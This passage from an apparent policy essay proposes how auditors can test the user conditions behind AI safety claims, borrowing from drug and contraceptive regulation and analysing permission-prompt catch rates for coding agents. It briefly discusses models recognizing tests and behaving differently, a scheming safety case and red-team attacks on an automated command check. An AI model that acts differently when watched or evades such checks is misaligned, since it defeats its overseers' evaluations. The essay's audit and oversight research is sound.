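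The international standard on device usability separates use errors from "abnormal use", roughly deliberate misuse that no reasonable change to the controls would prevent. Human factors testing could show why developers approve a dangerous command, but it wouldn't have done much about the people who asked Grok to undress strangers.

### Design first, warnings last

ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, sets the order in which manufacturers should consider remedies:

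1. make the design itself safer
2. add protective measures, such as guards and alarms
3. give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The manufacturer moves down the list only for risks it can't practicably deal with higher up. The EU's AI Act uses a similar order for high-risk systems. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 was stricter and didn't let manufacturers count information for users as reducing risk. Later editions dropped that rule, which was probably too strict, since clear instructions sometimes work.

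Keeping a coding agent away from the live database would be a safer design, and an automated check that blocks destructive commands would be a protective measure. A permission prompt works more like a warning than a protective measure, because it depends on people reading it.

### Perfect use and typical use

Contraceptive researchers publish two failure rates for each method. The perfect-use rate covers people who follow the instructions every time, and the typical-use rate covers everyone who relies on the method, including those who forget. For the combined pill, standard American estimates are 0.3% a year with perfect use and 7% with typical use. For a hormonal implant, both rates are about 0.1%, because the user doesn't have to do anything after a clinician inserts it.

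In these terms, the developer of the invented AI product from earlier advertised only its perfect-use rate.

Natural Cycles shows that a software company can publish both perfect-use and typical-use failure rates. Its app predicts a woman's fertile days from her temperature and the dates of her periods, and tells her when to use a condom or avoid sex. When the FDA authorized the app as a contraceptive in 2018, it reported failure rates of 1.8% a year with perfect use and 6.5% with typical use, based on more than 15,000 women. The typical-use rate includes pregnancies among women who had unprotected sex on days the app had correctly marked as fertile.

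The FDA also requires human factors tests of contraceptive apps. Users must be able to tell whether the app suits them, use it correctly from the labeling alone, and interpret its output. These requirements largely overlap with the three drug tests.

Publishing both rates doesn't guarantee honest advertising. In 2018 Britain's advertising regulator banned a Facebook ad that called Natural Cycles "highly accurate". The typical-use failure rate also depends on who the users are. Women who pay for an app and take their temperature in the morning are probably more careful than average, so the rate could rise if the app reached a wider public.

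### Slow, costly and unrepresentative

Opill is a birth control pill that had been available by prescription for decades. Its developer first met the FDA about nonprescription sale in 2015 and got approval eight years later. The developer had to abandon its first actual-use study because the electronic diary failed, and the second study ran for almost two years. About three million unintended pregnancies occurred in the United States each year during this period, and easier access to the pill might have prevented some of them. Experts quoted in Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook* expected the 2010 label comprehension guidance to make studies significantly larger and more expensive.

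The samples are also weak because companies recruit whoever is convenient instead of drawing a random sample of the public. For Opill's actual-use study, the FDA asked for at least 50 participants under 15, and the study ended up with 49, none of them aged 11. The FDA also asked for about 30% of participants to have limited literacy, but only 14% did. People who read poorly may make more mistakes, so the results probably overstate how well people follow instructions in real life.

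Participants in the Opill study also knew someone was watching. They signed a consent form, kept a diary, received reminders to update it and spoke to a nurse on the phone up to seven times. None of this applies to ordinary customers. These biases mostly make the product look better, so a failed test is usually more informative than a pass. But the Opill diaries show that a study can also fail because it measures behavior badly.

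### What carries over to AI

The distinction between understanding, choosing and doing applies directly to AI. If a developer surveys users and finds they know chatbots make mistakes, it has done something like a comprehension study, and a weak one if it didn't ask them to apply that knowledge. The survey doesn't show whether users check a drug dose that a chatbot gives them. The Oxford trial of chatbots and medical scenarios is the nearest AI equivalent of the later tests, although its participants were only playing patients.

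AI developers and auditors could also adopt regulators' statistical practices. They could set a pass mark before seeing the results, judge performance by the lower bound of the estimate, include people who read poorly, and report separately on the people or occasions where a mistake would be dangerous.

AI developers have an advantage because they can use logs to see what happened inside their product, instead of asking users to keep a diary. A coding tool's logs show which permission prompts a user approved and how quickly, but not whether the user read them. A chatbot's logs don't show what a user did after closing the window. A developer that relied on logs alone would therefore miss much of what actual-use studies are meant to measure.

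The biggest difference is that a chatbot has many more uses. Opill has one purpose, one dose and one label, and its comprehension study still had to test 14 key messages. People ask a chatbot about rashes, contracts and suicide, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. No developer could run an actual-use study for every use, but it could run them for a few where mistakes are common or serious. It would have to choose those uses well, and users would keep finding new ones.

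AI products also change much faster. Opill's tablet stayed the same during the studies, but its label went through three versions, and the FDA had to judge how far results from one version applied to the next. A chatbot's developer may replace the model several times in the two years that Opill's main study took, and each new model may make different mistakes and sound more or less confident. Findings about how people behave will probably stay valid longer than findings about a particular model. For example, if users click through prompts because there are too many, a new model won't fix that unless it shows them fewer.

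The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, so Merck had to produce evidence and accept the agency's decision. AI developers generally don't need permission to launch a chatbot in the United States, and they can decide whether to run such a study and whether to publish a bad result. But they can add a safeguard within days of finding a problem, while a drug company may have to file a new application.

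## How can an auditor test the conditions in an AI safety claim?

An outside auditor can find out how people use an AI product and whether its safety claim holds up, even without the FDA's power to demand evidence. No standard method exists for this. The procedure below combines steps from other fields and from separate pieces of AI research, and nobody seems to have published an audit that applies all these steps to one AI product.

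| Step | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect every user condition from the developer's documents and test designs | Klyman's line-by-line reading of usage policies |
| 2. Find the conditions without which the claim fails | Lists of critical tasks for medical devices |
| 3. Measure compliance on dangerous occasions | Anthropic's planted commands; the FDA's scores for people who shouldn't take a drug |
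| 4. Measure harm with and without compliance | Perfect-use and typical-use failure rates for contraceptives |
| 5. Recompute the claim | The FDA's estimate of pregnancies among everyday users of Opill |
| 6. Check whether the product's design or marketing encourages failure | NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot |
| 7. Restate the claim, redesign the product or restrict access | Anthropic's switch to auto mode; Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors |
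| 8. Repeat when usage changes | Merck's new study after it rewrote Mevacor's label |

The precedent for the first step is the weakest, because Klyman read policies and didn't look for conditions hidden in test designs.

### Finding the conditions that matter

An auditor can find hidden conditions, such as users keeping chats short or knowing which symptoms to mention, by comparing the people in a test with the people who use the product.

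This will produce a long list, and most of it won't matter to any particular claim. To shorten it, the auditor can take each condition, assume that nobody meets it, and see whether the claim still holds. In the invented example from earlier, the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 2% if nobody checks the output, so the claim depends on checking. By contrast, breaking Anthropic's rule against relying on Claude to trade securities wouldn't affect a claim about deleted files.

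Developers could make the conditions in a safety claim easier to test by listing their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they do this. It gave one company 50% on this criterion because the company acknowledged that its safety arguments need many assumptions but didn't say exactly what they were.

A safety case should state its assumptions, but it may not test them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on the Google DeepMind safety case mentioned earlier. The case assumed that people working under the company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this assumption, and they had counterexamples from other companies. In 2012, for instance, the trading firm Knight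 Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. The reviewers also recommended asking developers where a system will run, what oversight applies there and how long the safety case stays valid.

Barrett and colleagues went further and withdrew the assumption that human oversight would work when they adapted the same safety case for their fictional robot maker. They argued that the assumption didn't help the case because nobody had attached a number to it and no measurement could prove it wrong. They replaced it with a claim that the company's checks detect at least a stated share of a stated kind of attack, without too many false alarms.

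Auditors could likewise ask for any user condition to be restated in a form they can test. For example, "Developers review each command" is impossible to fail as written, so an auditor could ask for "Developers stop at least 95% of dangerous commands, including after 50 prompts" instead.

### Five sources of evidence

No single source can show how often users comply and what happens when they don't.

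| Source | What it shows best | Main bias | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What large numbers of real users click, type and switch off | Miss anything people do outside the product, and can't distinguish reading from clicking | The developer |
| Planted errors | Whether people catch a mistake that the auditor knows is there | The mistakes may be easier or harder than real ones, and people may behave better when watched | Whoever runs the test |
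| Trials with ordinary users | Whether people can meet the condition, and how well they do | Volunteers have less at stake than real users | The researchers |
| Surveys | Checks made elsewhere, and people's reasons for not checking | Poor memory, and a wish to seem careful | The polling organization |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, including kinds nobody had thought to test | Omit unnoticed harm and don't show how often things go well | Developers, regulators, courts and the press |

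These biases can be large. Almost half of the developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. In a public game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players caught about two-thirds of the threats across 40,000 plays. The players had chosen a game about spotting threats, whereas Anthropic's testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

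The game also shows that it can be hard to plant a fair error. One disputed command gave the agent access to a settings file where some developers, but not all, store passwords for other services, so whether approving it was a mistake depended on how the player's own computer was set up. An auditor should count an approval as a failure only after several experts have agreed that the planted command is dangerous.

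The closest American precedent for trials with ordinary users is a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how five organizations submitted seven AI applications for testing, in scenarios that included a meal planner. The pilot included field testing, which NIST (2025) defines as observing what happens when people use an application in realistic settings. Testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST says field tests can show how often an interaction affected someone for better or worse, and whom it affected. But NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the program isn't designed for oversight or certification. An auditor could borrow its methods, which NIST set out in a planning manual in September 2026, but would have to add a pass mark.

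Incident reports should become more common, because new laws on the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois deal with incident reporting, among other things (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These laws may not help much with conditions about everyday users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares risk categories and finds that the California and New York laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots and self-harm.

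### Reading people's chats

Usage logs raise the most serious privacy problem. To find out whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice, an auditor might have to read what they told it about their health. Users who agreed to a company's privacy policy probably didn't expect an auditor to read those conversations.

Often the auditor doesn't need to read users' conversations. A developer can run an agreed count on its own computers and give the auditor only the totals, and the auditor can test the counting method on made-up conversations. If someone has to read real conversations, Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments like the "clean rooms" that companies use to examine each other's records before a merger. An auditor could also use only accounts that have agreed to share data, as Anthropic has done. This is fairer to users, but those who agree may differ from those who don't.

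Planted errors and paid trials mostly avoid the privacy problem, and for many conditions they also provide better evidence than logs. They can't test conditions about suicidal users, because nobody could ethically recruit people in crisis to see whether a chatbot's safeguards fail. Logs are hard to replace in that case, and the auditor should accept less detail in exchange for stronger privacy.

### A worked example: permission prompts

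Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent is safe because users approve each action, and expects them to catch 95% of dangerous commands. If one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, users would approve about one dangerous command for every 20,000 prompts.

Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At that rate, 0.86 dangerous commands get through per 1,000 prompts, about 17 times as many as the developer expected.

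| Who or what does the checking | Share caught | Dangerous commands that get through per 1,000 prompts | Compared with the developer's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's expected user | 95% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 0.11 | 2.2 times |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.83 | 16.6 times |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.86 | 17.3 times |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.95 | 19 times |

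In a company where 100 developers each answer 100 prompts a day, ten dangerous commands would come up daily. The safety claim implies that one would get through every two days, but at the measured rate, between eight and nine would get through every day.

The measured catch rate of 13.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.6% to 15.8%, so between 0.84 and 0.88 dangerous commands get through per 1,000 prompts. Sampling error therefore makes little difference. The interval doesn't account for differences between paid testers and developers on real projects, but even if developers caught dangerous commands at three times the measured rate, almost 12 times as many would get through as the claim assumed.

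The late-session rate matters most to people who use agents heavily. In a session with 200 prompts, a user who catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards catches only 8% overall. A developer that tested only short sessions would measure 17%.

The assumed rate of one dangerous prompt in 1,000 is the least certain number in the example, and it affects every figure in the third column. It doesn't affect the comparisons in the last column, so an auditor can show that a claim is off by a factor of 17 without knowing how common dangerous commands are. Estimating the actual harm takes more information, including how many of these commands would do lasting damage if they ran. Leaking a customer database would count as lasting damage, but deleting a file that has a backup would not.

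The automated check also misses the 95% target, although by much less. Its catch rate, like a person's, depends on the commands in the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested an earlier version. An auditor should include deliberately ambiguous tasks in such a test, as well as obvious disasters.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Showing that users meet a high standard takes more testing than showing that they don't. If reviewers catch all 59 planted errors, an auditor can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such errors. If they miss one, the auditor needs 93 planted errors in total for the same confidence. Frequent errors would make reviewers more alert, so each reviewer should see only one or two, and the test could require 93 people.

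When a claim is badly wrong, the auditor would like to stop testing early. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this unless the auditor planned for it in advance. An auditor who checks the results after every observation, and stops as soon as they look bad, will eventually reject even a true claim.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a way around this that works like a series of bets. They designed it for testing AI systems, but the arithmetic also works for people. To test the 95% claim, an auditor could compare it with the possibility that reviewers catch only half of the errors. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each planted error:

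- if the reviewer misses the error, multiply the score by 10 (a miss has a 50% chance under one theory and 5% under the other)
- if the reviewer catches it, multiply by about 0.53 (50% divided by 95%).

If reviewers catch 95%, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test goes on. An auditor can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as the score reaches 20. Two misses in a row are enough to reach it, and at the rate Anthropic measured, about three audits in four would end after two planted errors. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

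The same paper warns that an auditor who finds no weak spots has shown that the product is sound only if the search was good enough to find any that existed. For example, an auditor who tested only alert reviewers in the morning could easily miss the fall in catch rates after 50 prompts.

### From the test to ordinary use

People may behave differently in a test, and so do some AI models. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite research by Anthropic that found signs that a model recognized it was being tested on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. They define the evaluation differential as:

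evaluation differential = rate of a behavior under test conditions − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score across testing and use can't reveal such a gap, because a model that behaves the same in both can have the same average as one whose behavior changes completely.

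The method limits each claim to what the evidence supports. A claim that a model *can* do something stays unchanged, because one example proves it. A claim about how often it does something becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may have to be removed. The audit report shows the original claim next to the restricted one and gives the reason for the change.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' method was written for models, but it also works for conditions about users. For example, "Permission prompts protect users from dangerous commands" could be narrowed to "In one study, paid testers blocked 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands." Anthropic similarly restricted one of its own results. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the automated check with synthetic examples, improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic told readers not to treat 7% as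 the miss rate on real traffic.

To estimate the gap, somebody has to decide what counts as ordinary use, and that decision can determine the result. A chatbot developer could define it as adults asking short factual questions, which would leave out lonely teenagers who use the chatbot late at night. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that if only the developer decides, the audit reproduces the imbalance of information it was supposed to correct. They want others to be able to challenge the definition, and they want independent auditors or organizations that use the product to take part in setting it.

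Developers know more than anyone else about how people use their products, so leaving them out would also be a mistake. An auditor could ask the developer for a definition based on its logs, invite users' groups or hospitals to propose others, and test several. If the claim holds under one definition and fails under another, the auditor should report that.

### Is it the users or the product?

When people fail to meet a condition, the product's design may be the cause. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users carry almost all the burden of overseeing AI agents but have hardly any of the tools they need to do it well. Laws and guidelines describe what overseers must be able to do, but barely address whether they realistically can.

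To test whether a product's design contributes to users' mistakes, an auditor can change one part of the product at a time. For example, half of the participants might see the usual permission prompts, while the rest see prompts that describe in plain words what the action does and whether the user can undo it. If the second group catches far more dangerous commands, the usual prompts were part of the reason users missed them. Yan used a similar method to compare ways of asking for permission.

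Marketing needs a similar test. The auditor can show people an advertisement and ask what they think they have to do to use the product safely. If most parents who see an advertisement about teenagers' safety don't know that their child needs their permission, the developer can't reasonably blame them for not giving it.

### What should happen to the claim?

A developer whose claim fails can restate it, redesign the product, or restrict who uses the product and for what. Restating is quick and costs almost nothing. In the invented example, the developer would advertise a harm rate of 0.86% instead of 0.1%. That may be enough when the harm is minor and falls on adults who can decide whether to accept it. Restating the claim doesn't help the people whose photos strangers gave to Grok, because they never chose to use the product.

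Redesign is usually better if a safeguard exists that works without the user's help. Anthropic's automated check is an example, but the safety claim still depends on a narrower condition, that users review high-stakes changes themselves. The next audit should measure how often they do. When no safeguard works well enough, the developer should stop offering the product for that use or to that group.

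The developer also has to repeat the test. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when an important one stops being true. They recommend periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, including user behavior. For a coding agent, a new default setting or a sharp rise in prompts per session would be a good reason to test again.

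Even if the product stays the same, new users might pass a test that they would fail a year later. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the skills and attention people need to supervise them.

### People who don't intend to comply

Measuring compliance doesn't help much with users who want to cause harm. They won't volunteer for a trial and are unlikely to admit their plans in a survey. Even if 99.9% of users obey a ban on making weapons, the other 0.1% could do enormous damage.

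The auditor should therefore assume that these people never comply and test whether the product is safe anyway. This requires hiring skilled testers to attack it and using logs to estimate how often real users try to do the same. If the claim fails without the condition, a usage policy can't make it true. The developer must either strengthen its safeguards or limit access to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

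### Who would do the audits?

Outside audits of AI companies are becoming more common. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes California laws that create a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems. OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Auditors who look only at these companies' models will miss failures that occur when people use them.

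Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for such audits, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and take most of what the company tells them at face value. At the next level, they spend months, examine internal records and repeat some of the company's own tests. The top two levels, which involve continuous access and aim to detect deliberate deception, aren't feasible yet.

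An auditor at the lowest level could run a trial with ordinary users, which requires little more than the product itself. Comparing the results with what real users do would take more access. Brundage and colleagues include system logs and user complaints among the records a company could share. But the methods they list for each level are mostly tests of models, reviews of documents and interviews with staff, and none is a trial with ordinary users. An auditor could therefore follow the list without finding out whether anyone reads a permission prompt.

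They also want to protect auditors who test in good faith, since rules like OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing could deter them. A company may also choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. Payment shouldn't depend on the result, and Brundage and colleagues would prefer that the audited company not pay the auditor directly.

Small developers can fairly object to the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next, though they call these figures very uncertain. Testing one user condition should be much cheaper. Paying 93 testers $100 each comes to $9,300, plus the cost of designing the study, and a developer whose users fail badly may find out after testing only a handful. A small company that builds on someone else's model could also rely on published research about similar products, as long as it says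 so. A company that can't afford any evidence can drop the claim that users will check.

### Has anyone tested a user condition?

No published third-party audit appears to have measured how often users meet a condition in an AI developer's safety claim and then recomputed the claim. Several pieces of work come close:

- Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands and changed its product, but it designed the study and chose what to publish.
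- Bean and colleagues tested whether laypeople could get good medical answers from chatbots, but they weren't auditing a particular company's claim.
- Common Sense Media independently tested alerts for parents who link accounts, but it didn't measure how many parents link them.
- NHTSA compared Tesla's monitoring with what drivers did, but only after hundreds of crashes.

The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case identified an untested assumption about oversight, but they had little contact with the company and no data to test the assumption. An auditor with access to logs and a modest budget for planted errors could test such an assumption for one coding agent now.

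### Gaming the numbers

Once a compliance rate affects whether a product passes, developers have a reason to raise the rate even if that makes no one safer. A company could make users wait five seconds before they can click "approve" and count the delay as reading time. It could also add many harmless prompts that are easy to answer correctly. Tesla's driver monitoring had a similar weakness.

An auditor can make this harder by counting caught errors instead of clicks or seconds, and by keeping the planted errors secret. Apollo Research did something similar when it tested Anthropic's automated check. It shared some attacks so that Anthropic could improve the check, then tested again with others that Anthropic never saw. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic couldn't tailor the check to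 these attacks, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to the ones it had seen.

Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a company might keep weakening a claim until it passes, hoping readers won't notice. They suggest a public registry that gives each claim its own number and records every later restriction. A parent or a hospital could then see that "safe for teenagers" had become "safe for teenagers in short conversations."

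### Who decides what is safe enough?

An audit can show that 0.86 dangerous commands get through per 1,000 prompts, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing lacks generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. Google DeepMind has said that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Its external reviewers replied that until society agrees, the company has to define severe harm itself. The reviewers had to use their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

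The threshold should limit harm rather than set a minimum compliance rate. In the invented example, a limit of 0.5% would require users to check about 79% of the time. If the developer added a safeguard that halved the harm from unchecked use, checking 56% of the time would be enough. A fixed compliance target would not reflect that improvement and would lead the developer to press users to check more often.

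Developers understand their products best, but they shouldn't choose the threshold because they profit from a lenient one. Auditors shouldn't choose it either, because they would be grading against their own standard, often for a client who pays them. Adults with honest figures can reasonably decide how much risk to accept for themselves, but not for a child or for a stranger whose data their agent might leak.

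A public regulator should set the limit on the risk of death, serious injury and harm to people who never chose the product, after hearing from developers and the people at risk. Regulators can be slow and may know less than the companies, but they answer to the public and can apply one limit to every competitor. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which governments set a level of risk in certain areas and private organizations find efficient ways to stay below it. A developer could choose its own limit for minor harm to adult users, provided it publishes that limit before the test.

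Until regulators act, an auditor can check developers' safety claims against the numbers those claims rely on. If a company calls its agent safe because users will catch 95% of dangerous commands, but tests show that users catch 13.6%, the agent doesn't meet the company's own standard.
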